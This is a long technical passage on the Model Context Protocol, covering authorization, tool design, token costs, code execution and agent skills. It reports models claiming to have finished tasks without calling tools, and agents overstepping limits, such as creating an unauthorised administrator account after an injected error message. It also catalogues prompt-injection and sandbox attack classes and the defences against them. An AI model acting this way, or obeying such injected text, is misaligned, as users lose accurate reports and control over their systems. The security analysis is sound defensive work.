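The July version also deprecates three features. Roots let a server request the list of folders it should work in, sampling let it use the host's model, and logging let it send log messages through the protocol. A server should now take folders as tool arguments or from its configuration, call a model provider directly, and log through ordinary channels. The deprecated features will keep working for at least twelve months. To replace sampling, the server's operator has to change the code, have an account with a model provider, pay for the calls, and send the user's text to that provider.

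Old and new versions of MCP will coexist for some time. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counted over 950 servers in Claude's directory on release day, when Claude's support for the new version was still rolling out. A client that supports both versions can try `server/discover` first and fall back to the handshake if the server doesn't recognise that method.

### Who issues the token, and for whom

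Authorization in MCP is optional, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) defines it only for HTTP. It builds on OAuth, the standard behind most "log in with" buttons. Besides the client and the MCP server it involves an authorization server, which logs the user in and issues the tokens. This can be part of the same service or separate, such as an employer's login system. The steps are as follows:

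1. The client calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses, tells the client where to find its metadata and usually names the scopes (permissions) that the call needs.
2. The metadata identifies the authorization server. The client fetches that server's own description and records its identifier, called the issuer.
3. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server. Its request names the scopes and the one MCP server that the token is for, and includes a scrambled version of a secret that the client has just made up.
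4. The user approves. The browser returns to the client with a code and, ideally, the issuer's identifier.
5. The client compares this identifier with the one it recorded. If they match, it sends the code and the unscrambled secret to the authorization server and receives an access token. Someone who intercepted the code couldn't redeem it without the secret.
6. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks that the token names it as the intended recipient.

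Without the check in step 6, a malicious calendar server could use the token it receives to access the user's database server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids an MCP server from passing the client's token on to another service, so the tool server needs a second token, issued by GitHub, to open a pull request.

The agent can do no more at GitHub than that second token allows. An operator may, for convenience, give the tool server one powerful GitHub token for all users. The server is then in the position of Hardy's compiler, because GitHub will accept any request the server makes, and only the server's own checks prevent one user from reading another's repositories.

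The comparison in step 5 prevents a mix-up attack. Suppose a harness connects to an employer's server and a hobby project's server, and an attacker runs the hobby project's authorization server. The attacker tries to make the client treat a code from the employer's login as one from the hobby project, so that the client sends the code to the attacker. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* notes that MCP is unusually exposed to this attack because one client deals with many authorization servers, which it often discovers while running. The protection still has a gap because MCP only recommends that authorization servers send their identifier. If a server neither sends it nor advertises that it will, the client continues without the check. A later version of MCP will probably require servers to send it.

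Tokens also tend to accumulate scopes. If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server rejects the call and names the missing scope, and the client requests a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new one. This saves the user from approving everything again, but a client that began with read access can end a long session with far more access than the current task requires. None of these checks stops prompt injection, because a model that has followed instructions in a hostile bug report still makes its calls with a valid token.

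### Required and recommended safeguards

The specification separates what an implementation must do from what it should do, and an implementer can set the second kind aside.

| Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|
| Server checks tool inputs, controls access, limits the rate of calls and sanitises outputs | Required |
| HTTP server checks the `Origin` header | Required |
| Client distrusts annotations from servers it doesn't trust | Required |
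| Server accepts only tokens meant for it and never passes them on | Required if it uses authorization |
| Client compares the issuer when the reply includes one | Required if it uses authorization |
| A human can refuse tool calls | Recommended |
| Client shows the user a call's arguments before sending them | Recommended |
| Client checks results before the model reads them | Recommended |
| Client logs calls and sets time limits | Recommended |
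| Local HTTP server accepts connections only from its own machine | Recommended |
| Authorization | Optional |

The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it leaves the form of interaction to the host, so a host that runs every call unattended still complies. A server's designer therefore can't assume that anyone will see an approval prompt before `delete_repository` runs. If an operation is irreversible, the server should impose its own check or not offer the tool.

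The required safeguards work only if people implement them, as the Ruby library's missing check shows. Some are also vague. The specification doesn't define what sanitising a tool's output means, so a developer could claim to have done it by stripping out malformed characters, even if the server still passes on a bug report full of injected instructions.

### Many narrow tools or a few general ones

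MCP lets developers decide how to divide a service into tools. GitHub could appear as dozens of narrow tools, one per operation, or as a single `github` tool with an `action` argument. In *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026) tested this choice by building four interfaces to the same simulated services. They wrote 81 tasks in nine fields, including smart homes, farming and healthcare, and ran nine models three times on each combination of task and interface, for 8,748 runs. The models had 268 million to 20.9 billion parameters, small enough to run on one modest graphics card.

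One task was to set up a house's security for the night. With one tool per operation, the reference solution took eight calls, such as `set_device` and `read_sensor`. With four tools organised by kind of task, it took three calls, including `set_room_mode`, which adjusts a whole room. It took five calls with two tools, one for reading and one for making changes, and also five with a single tool for everything.

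| Tools offered | Tasks completed | Arguments correct | Runs without any tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10, one per operation | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4, by kind of task | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2, reading and changing | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

Eight of the nine models had their best completion rate with four tools. With a single tool, models often answered without calling it, sometimes claiming they had done the job. They picked the right tool most reliably when choosing between two, but still had to fill in more complicated arguments.

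The benefit of the four-tool interface may come from matching tools to tasks rather than from the number of tools, so this isn't evidence that every server should have four. In the security example, that interface also needed the fewest calls because its tools did more of the job at once. The largest interface had only ten tools, so we can't tell from the experiment what happens with 70. The simulated services gave fixed replies, and much larger models may do better with any of the four designs.

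In tests by Paschalides and colleagues, average completion ranged from 19% to 76% between models but only from 36% to 49% between interfaces, so choosing a model that calls tools reliably should come first. They also conclude that interface design can outweigh model size, because a 3.2-billion-parameter model with the best interface beat the 20.9-billion-parameter model with a worse one. But the smaller model won even when both had four tools, by 61% to 44%. The larger model produced errors, mostly malformed calls, in over half its runs.

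For the GitHub server, the results favour a single `create_pull_request` tool that also accepts reviewers and labels over three separate tools for those steps. Confinement is a reason not to merge everything. If reading and changing data are handled by separate tools, a harness can approve all reads automatically and a gateway can block the tools that make changes by name. With a single `github` tool, both would have to interpret the arguments to tell reads from changes.

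### What a catalogue of tools costs

Because the harness resends the definitions on every turn, the cost of a catalogue in input tokens is

```
turns × total size of the definitions
```

With 44 tools of 250 tokens each, the definitions total 11,000 tokens, which adds up to 220,000 input tokens over 20 turns. Caching lowers the price of the repeated text, but the definitions still fill 5.5% of a 200,000-token context window on every turn.

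Real servers vary widely in how many tokens their tool definitions use. Ronacher measured about 8,000 tokens for the Sentry server, which comes to 160,000 over 20 turns. Haldar recalls a GitHub server with about 70 tools that took up roughly a third of the context window, and blames the server's design, not the protocol. If the window held 200,000 tokens, that would be almost 1,000 tokens per tool, four times the figure in the example above. A designer should count the tokens in the actual definitions before deciding that a catalogue is small enough.

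### Deferred loading and tool search

The obvious remedy is to add a tool to the prompt only when the agent needs it, but this makes the provider charge full price for the whole conversation again. Tool definitions come near the start of the prompt, so inserting one invalidates the cache for everything after it. Ronacher adds that the model also loses its earlier reasoning.

Deferred loading, which Anthropic introduced in late 2025, avoids this. The harness declares all the tools to the provider when the conversation starts, but the provider leaves most of them out of the prompt. The model has a search tool instead. When it searches for, say, "pull request", the matching definitions enter the conversation after the text already in the cache. The model can then call those tools normally.

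Suppose the search tool takes up 500 tokens and the agent finds four tools of 250 tokens each on its third turn. Over 20 turns, the search tool uses 10,000 tokens and the four definitions use 17,000, because they stay in context for the remaining 17 turns. The total of 27,000 is about an eighth of the original 220,000. The saving shrinks if the agent needs many of the tools, and a catalogue of five tools isn't worth searching.

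The agent now has to look for a tool that it may not know exists. Ronacher reported in December 2025 that Anthropic's search only matched patterns of characters, so a search for "ticket" could miss a tool called `create_issue`. The set of tools also had to stay fixed for the whole conversation. Ronacher found skills more effective because their short summaries stay in the prompt, whereas many MCP descriptions are too long to load in advance and too short to explain how to use the tool. This is one programmer's experience, without measurements, and agents often fail to open skills too. A designer can still borrow the idea by adding a one-line summary of each group of tools to the harness's standing instructions. The July 2026 version of MCP didn't add such summaries.

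### WebMCP and Agent2Agent

WebMCP is a proposed browser standard that lets a web page offer tools to an agent working in the browser. The page's own code registers each tool with a name, a description and an argument schema, much as an MCP server would. A shop's page might offer `add_to_basket`, which the agent can call instead of finding and clicking the right button. The tool runs inside the page with the user's existing login, so the site's owner doesn't need a separate server or a new token. However, the tools exist only while the page is open, and the agent acts with the user's permissions on that site. Every site the agent visits can also present its own tool definitions to the model.

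Agent2Agent, which Google released in 2025, connects an agent to another agent. The remote agent publishes a card that lists what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The calling agent sends it a message, such as a request to book a venue for 40 people, and can follow the task's progress, answer questions and collect the results. The protocol deliberately hides the remote agent's tools, memory and reasoning. This lets two companies cooperate without revealing how their systems work, but the calling agent has less information about what will happen than it would with a well-described MCP tool. It can see from the card that the remote agent books venues, but not which suppliers that agent will contact or what it will tell them about the customer.

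## Letting the agent write code that calls tools

Deferred loading keeps unused definitions out of the prompt, but the result of every call still passes through the model. Suppose a user asks which customers owe the most on overdue invoices, and the invoices are in a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows. With ordinary tool calls, the agent requests the rows and all of them enter the context window. At 30 tokens a row, they take up 300,000 tokens, too many for a 200,000-token window. Even if they did fit, the model would have to compare the amounts by reading them, which is slow and error-prone. With a code-execution interface, the agent can write a program that reads the rows and prints only the answer.

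### The four phases

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into four phases. The agent first finds the tools it needs. In Anthropic's design, each tool is a file in a folder named after its server, so the agent lists the folders and opens only the relevant files. Other harnesses provide a search function instead. The invoice question needs just one tool, which reads rows from a spreadsheet.

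Next, the model writes a program for the whole task:

```
rows = sheets.get_rows("invoices")
overdue = [r for r in rows if r["status"] == "overdue"]
overdue.sort(key=lambda r: r["amount"], reverse=True)
print(len(rows), len(overdue))
print(overdue[:5])
```

The harness then runs the program in a sandbox, an environment that restricts the files, network addresses and system calls available to a process. Inside the sandbox, `sheets.get_rows` is a stub that passes each call out to the harness, which calls the real tool and sends the rows back to the program.

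Finally, the model receives the printed lines, which here are two counts and five rows, or perhaps 200 tokens. If the program crashed or the answer looks wrong, the model writes a new version and the harness runs it.

The model receives only what the program prints. If the program uses a case-sensitive filter for "overdue", it drops rows marked "Overdue", and the answer still looks plausible. Printing a count for each status would expose the problem and add little output. Some filters can't be written as code. For example, the model has to read complaint letters to pick out the angriest ones.

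### From CodeAct to Code Mode

The idea is older than MCP. In early 2024, Wang, Chen and colleagues proposed CodeAct in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. A CodeAct agent writes every action as Python code. They compared this with writing actions as JSON or as text in a fixed format, using 17 models and 82 tasks that usually required several tools. Counting ties, 12 of the models had their best success rate with Python. The strongest, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and it needed about two fewer turns per task with Python. None of the open-weight models solved more than 16% in any format, so Python mostly helped models that could already program well.

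Cloudflare applied the idea to MCP in September 2025. In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai describe a harness that turns MCP servers' tool definitions into TypeScript functions and gives the model a single tool, which runs TypeScript. They argue that models are better at writing code than at calling tools because they have seen code from millions of real projects, while most of the tool calls they have seen are contrived examples that developers wrote for training. MCP is still useful here because it lets the harness connect to any service, log in and get the documentation in the same way.

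Anthropic followed with a proposal in November, claiming that code execution could cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000, or by 98.7%. It illustrates these numbers with an agent that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a Salesforce record, but doesn't describe a measured experiment. The saving comes from opening only the files for the tools the agent needs instead of loading the definitions of every connected tool, so deferred loading could achieve most of it without any code. In this example, the code itself saves tokens by moving the transcript without passing it through the model, which could otherwise add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting.

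Anthropic soon built the method into its API as "programmatic tool calling" and measured a much smaller saving. According to *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, average token use on complex research tasks fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points on two tests.

InfoQ (2026) reported that by April 2026 Cloudflare had also moved the method into the tool server. A later post by Carey, also titled *Code Mode*, describes an MCP server that covers all 2,500 or so endpoints of Cloudflare's API with two tools, `search` and `execute`. Each takes a JavaScript program as its argument, and the server runs it. The two definitions use about 1,000 tokens, whereas one tool per endpoint would use 1.17 million. Any MCP client can use such a server, because the agent's side doesn't need a sandbox.

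### Effects on tokens, time and quality

Felendler and colleagues compared code execution with ordinary MCP calls on MCP-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that use real MCP servers. They selected 10 of its 28 servers, including Wikipedia, Reddit, weather data, a unit converter and scientific computing. Of their 34 tasks, 20 needed one server, 10 needed two and 4 needed three. They ran GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on the tasks with each interface and scored the results using three judges built on GPT-4o.

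Code-writing agents used fewer tokens, fewer turns and less time on average than ordinary agents, with every model and number of servers tested. They finished most tasks with a single program, while ordinary agents often needed dozens of turns. The token savings grew as tasks involved more servers. However, more of the code runs were unusually slow, mainly because the agent spent a long time searching for tools.

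Code execution and single calls produced about the same quality on most tasks. Code execution did worse on some of the three-server tasks, typically because the program left out a branch that the task turned out to need. An agent making single calls can notice such a problem partway through and adjust. Single calls also did better on some Wikipedia and Reddit tasks, where the agent has to read, summarise and refine in steps. Code suited the arithmetic and unit-conversion servers. The quality comparison is rough because there were only four three-server tasks and the judges were built on one of the models under test.

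*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) measured the savings more precisely with 119 tasks on 12 simulated servers with 42 tools in total. The agents used three open-weight models.

| Model | Single calls | Code | Code, without descriptions of what tools return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7%, 26,602 tokens | 99.2%, 4,362 tokens | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6%, 16,779 tokens | 89.1%, 5,112 tokens | 66.4% |
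| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1%, 74,608 tokens | 55.5%, 7,553 tokens | 16.0% |

The percentages are success rates, and the token counts are averages per task. Gemma's improvement in success rate could be due to chance, but the other two improvements are clear.

The last column matters most to anyone designing tools. The model has to write code that processes a result before the result exists, so it needs to be told whether the tool returns a list or a single record and what the fields are called. Without this information, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse with code than with single calls. Many tool definitions don't provide it. In Varda and Pai's example, the generated TypeScript allows the tools to return anything. MCP's optional output schema is the natural place for the missing description, although Rai wrote the descriptions by hand and didn't test output schemas.

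These savings again mix two causes, because the code-writing agents also searched for their tools, while the others had every definition in the prompt. Rai separated the causes by having a small model pick the tools in advance for both interfaces. Switching from single calls to code then cut Qwen's token use per task from 15,099 to 5,703 and raised its success rate from 82.4% to 98.3%. Code therefore saves many tokens even when the agent starts with a smaller set of tools. The tasks all came from 21 templates and the simulated tools replied instantly, so the figures may differ on real services.

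In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared code with JSON calls in 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models, using 309 items from a standard function-calling test. Eleven models did at least as well with code. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, scored 20 to 27 points lower with code because they wrote the characters `\n` where the program needed an actual line break, which crashed any program longer than one line. The tools in this test only returned their own arguments, so it measures whether models write correct calls, not whether they complete tasks.

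Patel and colleagues also had models make many independent calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 made up to 70 JSON calls without an error, but it left some out every time it attempted 100. It made all 100 when it wrote a program to call the tools. Programs used fewer tokens than JSON calls only above about 26 calls, because the instructions for writing them take up a fixed number of tokens.

On realistic office work, calling tools from code mainly reduces token use. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 174 tasks in a simulated software company and 480 in banking, consulting and law. It compared single tool calls with programs that could use only the same fixed catalogue of tools. Programs used 15% to 57% fewer tokens, depending on the model and the set of tasks. They raised scores by 3.5 points in the software company but didn't clearly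 change them in the professional tasks. Programs also failed more often than single calls. In the software company, about 35% of programs returned an error, compared with 7% of single calls.

Agents with an unrestricted shell scored 21 points higher than those limited to restricted programs in the software company and 8 points higher on the professional tasks. Mak and colleagues therefore recommend restricted programs mainly to organisations whose security or compliance rules require a fixed catalogue.

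### Why the attack surface changes

When a model requests a single tool call, the harness receives the tool's name and arguments before the call runs, so it can check them against the schema, block the call or ask the user. A program is harder to check in advance because many of the values it will pass to tools don't exist until it runs. If the program contains `delete_branch(name)` and an earlier tool call supplies `name`, the code doesn't show which branch will be deleted.

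Code that calls tools also creates a second way for tool results to do harm. In the ordinary loop, a hostile bug report can only work by misleading the model. But a program might paste the report's title into a shell command or a database query, and an attacker can write a title that adds another command. Programmers have had to guard against this mistake in ordinary software for decades. It can happen even if the model never reads the title, so a model that resists prompt injection perfectly can still write a program with this flaw.

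Felendler and colleagues list sixteen classes of attack. Ten are ways for an attacker to get in, and the other six are kinds of damage that can follow.

| Phase | Classes of attack |
|---|---|
| Finding tools | Instructions hidden in file or folder names; tool names that misrepresent what a tool does |
| Writing the program | Hostile text that steers the code; misleading error messages that steer the next version |
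| Running the program | Tool output that the program runs as code; output that alters a command or query; harmful content that stays disguised until the program decodes it |
| Returning the result | False values that corrupt a decision; malformed replies that confuse the program reading them; false information about permissions |
| Damage to the runtime and beyond | Running arbitrary code; misusing system functions; sending data out; reaching files outside the permitted folders; exhausting memory or processor time; trying to escape the sandbox |

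Felendler and colleagues tried one attack from each of the first four phases against agents that managed a database of door passes. In the first, text attached to a file led the agent to reverse the user's condition, so it listed the people who did not have access to a door. In the second, a tool's description called for a step that broke the database connection, and the agent rewrote and reran its program endlessly. In the third, a tool returned the wrong person's pass, so the agent's correctly written query listed that person's doors. In the fourth and most serious, an error message contained an instruction, and the agent's next program created an unauthorised administrator account before going back to the user's question. All four attacks worked on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, though the paper doesn't report success rates.

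They class the attacks that used the wrong pass and the error message as specific to code execution, which seems doubtful. An agent making single calls would probably also put the wrong pass into its next query. MCP recommends showing tool errors to the model, so a malicious error message can reach an ordinary agent too. A more convincing difference is that the harness reruns programs automatically, and one program can make several harmful calls before a person can step in.

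A small pilot by Rai also suggests that code doesn't make the model itself easier to mislead. Instructions hidden in tool results succeeded in 14.8% of 108 runs with single calls and 9.3% of 108 runs with code, a difference that could be due to chance. When a small model picked two or three tools for the program in advance, no attack succeeded, mostly because the tools the attacker wanted weren't available. The pilot used one model and six tasks, and Rai wrote the attacks.

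### Confining the program

Since the harness can't fully check a program by inspecting its code, the main protection is to limit what any program can do. In the design Varda and Pai describe, the sandbox has no internet access, and the program can affect the outside world only by calling the tool functions. The harness holds the access tokens and adds them to each request after it leaves the sandbox, so the program can't leak them. The program can still leak other data, such as a customer's address, through any tool that sends messages, just as Lampson's confined program could leak data by hiding it in a bill.

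Every tool call crosses the sandbox's boundary, so the harness can check the actual arguments there as the program runs. It can also keep private data from the model. In a design Anthropic suggests, the harness replaces email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the model sees any output, and restores the real values when the program passes them to another tool.

This check is harder when the tool server runs the program, as Cloudflare's API server does. The only call visible to the harness and any company gateway is `execute`, so rules based on tool names can't restrict what the program does. The server and the access token have to set the limits instead. Carey describes how the user selects the token's permissions when connecting to Cloudflare's server.

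All four attacks on the door-pass database worked through tools that the program was allowed to call, so none needed to escape the sandbox. Felendler and colleagues therefore added checks around the sandbox. Before the program runs, one check rejects dangerous constructs in the code, and a separate language model looks for instructions in tool names and descriptions. If it finds any, it stops the run and alerts the user. A container, time limits and monitoring restrict the program while it runs. After the run, and before the agent reads any output, a language model compares the result with the user's request and blocks results or error messages that contain instructions.

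These defences stopped all four attacks in every trial. But Felendler and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the defences and adapted to them, or report how often the checks block harmless work. Two of the checks also rely on language models that hostile text might fool too. The result shows that the defences can stop known attacks, but not that they would work reliably in real use.

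### When the extra machinery is worth it

Code execution is most useful when tools return a lot of data and the answer is short. In Anthropic's example, a manager asks which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budgets. The program goes through more than 2,000 expense items and returns two or three names. Anthropic also recommends code execution for workflows with three or more dependent calls and for repeating an operation over many items, such as checking 50 endpoints. Single calls are simpler for a quick lookup and better when the model should reason about each result before choosing the next step.

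Individual tool calls are also usually better than a program when each action needs a person's approval. Suppose an agent's program finds the pull requests that have passed their tests and merges them. If the user approves the program before it runs, they agree to the merges without knowing which pull requests will be included. If they approve each merge separately, the program has to stop partway through and wait for them, perhaps overnight.

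In early June 2026, Cloudflare's *Codemode* documentation still told developers to use ordinary tool calls for tools that need approval, because programs couldn't pause. Programs could pause by the end of the month. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* explains that when a program reaches a call that needs approval, the harness records the call and ends the run. Once the user approves, the harness reruns the program from the start, using the recorded results of earlier calls instead of repeating them. It then makes the approved call and continues.

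This works only if the program makes the same calls in the same order each time. A program that branches on the current time or sends several calls in parallel may do something different on the second run, and the harness then stops it with an error. Rejecting a call doesn't undo the earlier ones. A separate rollback command can, but only for tools whose developers have written an undo operation.

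A simpler arrangement is to let programs only read data and have the agent make each consequential change in a separate tool call. Anthropic's API lets developers choose which tools programs may call. They could allow programs to list pull requests and fetch test results but not to merge. The agent would then gather the facts with one program and request each merge separately, with the repository and branch visible to the user. This also limits the damage from a crash, because rerunning a program that only reads usually does no harm.

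## Deciding what the agent should be able to do

An interface can expand what an agent does by adding authority, such as a login to a service the agent couldn't reach before, or competence, meaning knowledge of how to use the authority it already has. The pull-request skill adds competence, because the agent already had `gh` and a GitHub login and could have opened the same pull request if it had known the team's procedure. A tool server for the company's payroll adds authority, because the agent couldn't have changed a salary without it, whatever instructions it was given.

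An addition gives an agent new authority if it lets the agent do something that knowing the added text wouldn't be enough to let it do. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction, describing MCP tools as extending the actions open to an agent and skills as supplying context. Many additions provide both authority and context. For example, a tool server usually comes with a credential and definitions that explain how to use the server.

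The distinction is useful when an agent fails at a task. Better instructions can't replace a missing permission. A login with broader permissions rarely helps an agent that doesn't know which field to fill in, and it increases the damage the agent can do.

### Whether a skill adds attack surface

A skill grants no permission, but it could still add security risk. *Agent skills vs Model Context Protocol*, a guide for IT departments, warns that a malicious skill could lead an agent to read sensitive files and send them out. Yet the same guide states that skills "do not expand an agent's attack surface beyond what it already has", because if an agent can already run shell commands and read files, a skill only supplies instructions for using those abilities.

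*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that installing a skill lets it direct the agent but gives it no privilege that the session didn't already have. This is mostly right, but the `allowed-tools` field is an exception because it skips permission prompts. If the user's approval was the only limit on an action, a skill that removes the prompt adds to the agent's authority.

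A skill still adds attack surface. An attack surface includes every place where an outsider can influence a system, and the agent follows the instructions in a skill's folder. Hardy's compiler had long had permission to overwrite the billing file, but the bills were safe until a user directed the compiler at that file.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, tested whether skills that contain no harmful instructions can still lead agents to act unsafely. They gave five fairly small models the same requests, tools and permissions, with and without relevant skills. The requests covered simulated household chores, online services and computer use, and each harmless request had a harmful counterpart. With skills, the agents' success rate on harmless requests rose by an average of 10.3 percentage points. The share of harmful requests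 on which they took at least one unsafe action rose by the same amount, from about 43% to 53%, and it increased for every model on every benchmark. In one case, an agent refused to microwave a phone when it had no skills, but microwaved it when given skills, despite recognising the danger.

Zhang and colleagues compared how one model, Qwen3-30B, handled each harmful request with and without skills. Of the 151 requests it handled safely without skills, 50 led to an unsafe action with them, while 11 of the 165 it had handled unsafely became safe. In 24 of the 50 runs that became unsafe, the agent never completed the harmful task, so a test that counted only completed tasks would have missed them.

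Agents given random skills had an unsafe rate of 43.4%, about the same as agents given none, so a longer prompt doesn't explain the increase seen with relevant skills. A relevant skill seems to help an agent carry out a request whether or not the request is harmful. The increase may be smaller in more capable models. The harmful requests came from the user, so the experiment doesn't show whether skills make an agent more likely to obey instructions hidden in a document.

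A skill can also lead the agent to install and run code that it could already have installed but had no reason to. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and found signs that half of them could involve shell commands. Of the 2,871 that declared dependencies, 99% left at least one without a fixed version. If someone publishes a harmful update to such a package, the agent may install and run it with the user's permissions, even though neither the user nor the skill's author has changed anything.

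Finally, a skill stays in force after the user has stopped thinking about it. Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026), in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, call installation a standing authorisation. They had students inspect three skills whose scripts were harmless but whose instructions were risky. One, for routine maintenance, told the agent to treat related follow-up actions as already approved and to ask only about obviously unrelated ones. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) uses the term "consent gap" for the difference between what the user approved at installation and what the skill can do when it runs. A skill that can write files may even change how the agent behaves in sessions that don't load it.

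A skill doesn't change the worst thing the agent could do, except through `allowed-tools`, but it can make that outcome much more likely. How much this matters depends on how tightly the agent is confined.

### A terminal against a catalogue of tools

ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT departments and other office services, has tested how much agents gain from a more general interface. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) compares three kinds of agent on 729 tasks: 330 on ServiceNow's own platform, 192 on the code-hosting service GitLab and 207 on ERPNext, which handles a company's orders, stock and accounts.

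One agent used a publicly available MCP server for each platform, with the tools its developers had chosen. Another clicked through each platform's web pages in a browser. The third had a terminal, file storage and a login for each platform's API (its interface for programs). Each agent ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For tasks that required a change, a program checked the platform's records before and after the attempt. The ranges below run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

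| Agent | ServiceNow | GitLab | ERPNext | All tasks | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP catalogue | 11.5–18.5% | 45.2–48.9% | 55.6–68.9% | 32.9–39.2% | $0.11–0.58 |
| Browser | 62.1–77.6% | 81.4–84.6% | 61.8–81.6% | 68.9–79.9% | $0.43–3.97 |
| Terminal | 73.6–79.1% | 71.3–80.2% | 67.6–76.8% | 72.7–78.7% | $0.09–1.22 |

The terminal agents solved about twice as many tasks as the agents with MCP catalogues. They did about as well as the browser agents and cost less with every model.

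One task was to order an iPad Pro. The agent with the MCP catalogue found the product but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket and failed the task. The terminal agent at first got its quotation marks wrong and sent requests to addresses that didn't exist. It then saved the order details in a file, tried other addresses and placed the order.

Offering more tools didn't help. The ServiceNow server had 83 tools, the GitLab server 81 and the ERPNext server only 7, yet it was on ERPNext that the agents came closest to matching the terminal's results. The ERPNext tools could create, read and update any type of record, whereas most of the ServiceNow tools each handled one specific operation.

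### Why the catalogues fell short

Bechard and colleagues made two further comparisons to find the cause of the terminal's lead. They found that 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks needed an operation that the MCP server had no tool for. They therefore compared the agents again on only the 444 tasks, across the three platforms, that every kind of agent could in principle complete. On these tasks, the terminal's lead shrank from 35–40 points to 15–22.

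Much of the remaining gap came from tools that existed but accepted too few fields. For example, a `create_incident` tool may let the agent set only a handful of values when the underlying API accepts dozens. If a task requires one of the other values, the agent can't complete it.

In the other comparison, the agent had no shell or files, only a single tool, `api_call`, which sent any request to the platform's API with the login attached. It solved 73.5% of all 729 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79.2% with Claude Opus 4.6. The terminal agent solved 72.7% and 78.7% with the same models, at roughly four to five times the cost.

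An MCP server could offer `api_call` as one of its tools, and Cloudflare's server already does something similar. The poor results therefore come from the catalogues' limited coverage of each service, not from the protocol. The comparison also shows that most of the terminal's advantage did not come from the terminal itself. These tasks mostly took a few API calls on one platform, so a shell may matter more for bulk work.

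With a general tool, the model also has to work out which requests to send. When Paschalides and colleagues gave small models several interfaces to the same services, they did worst with a single tool. The models that Bechard and colleagues used were larger and probably knew much about these platforms from training. With two smaller open-weight models, the terminal agent's success rate fell to 46.1% and 54.5%, but it still beat the MCP catalogue agent's 23.4% and 31.9%. The catalogue agents' success rates fell far less, perhaps because a weaker model doesn't have to construct requests when it has ready-made tools.

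Even the terminal agents would need supervision. The ServiceNow tasks came in 33 types, each with ten versions that differed in details such as names and dates. With Claude Opus 4.6, the terminal agent solved 79% of the tasks, but all ten versions of only 41% of the types. The agents with the MCP catalogue didn't solve all ten versions of any type, whichever model they used.

### Adding competence without authority

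Bechard and colleagues also tested how much an agent gains from added competence when its login and tools stay the same. They let the terminal agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, write skills for itself as it worked through each platform's tasks. Its success rate rose by 5.3 percentage points on ERPNext, 3.4 on ServiceNow and 1.6 on GitLab, but the agent went through the tasks only once, so gains this small could be due to chance. The average cost per task fell by 44% on ServiceNow and 24% on ERPNext, and rose slightly on GitLab.

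The agent mostly used the skills to record pitfalls it had run into. On ERPNext, for example, it noted that the setting `so_required=1` allows invoices without a sales order, the opposite of what the name suggests. It wrote 25 skills for ERPNext and only two for GitLab, whose API the model apparently already knew. This fits the earlier evidence that models write more useful skills after doing the work than before it.

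Access to official documentation helped less reliably. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by about 5 points on ERPNext but lowered it by about 6 on ServiceNow. ERPNext's documentation describes each type of record and how to create it. ServiceNow's mostly explains the web pages, and the agent used up many of its calls reading it.

Skills and documentation could not have helped the agent that had no tool for ordering an iPad. Skills that an agent writes for itself are also risky, because hostile text it reads in one task may end up in the instructions for the next. Bechard and colleagues advise treating these skills as untrusted input.

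### What the interface costs

Another argument for the command line is that it saves the tokens a tool catalogue would use. Published estimates of MCP's token overhead range from about 3 to 35 times. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, tried to measure this overhead with one fixed task. The agent had to find an issue in a private GitHub repository, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and report how many files a folder contained.

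They used seven harnesses and five models, though not in every combination. They ran five of the harnesses on the task both with GitHub's official MCP server, which has 44 tools, and with `gh` on the command line. The other two, pi and Tau, are small programs that don't support MCP.

In 13 cases, the same harness and model completed the task through both MCP and the command line. The MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93. Repeats of the same run typically differed by a factor of 1.5, and nine of the 13 ratios were within that range. Neither interface consistently used more input tokens in this experiment.

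The harness made a larger and more consistent difference. On the command line, with no MCP server attached, the median completed run used about 14,700 input tokens in pi and 410,800 in Claude Code, or 28 times as many. The Claude Code figure comes from only two runs, and the mix of models differed. But Codex and the other three harnesses that support both interfaces also used at least five times as many tokens as pi. One reason is that a general-purpose harness sends many tool definitions of its own. Claude Code sends 27 even without a server.

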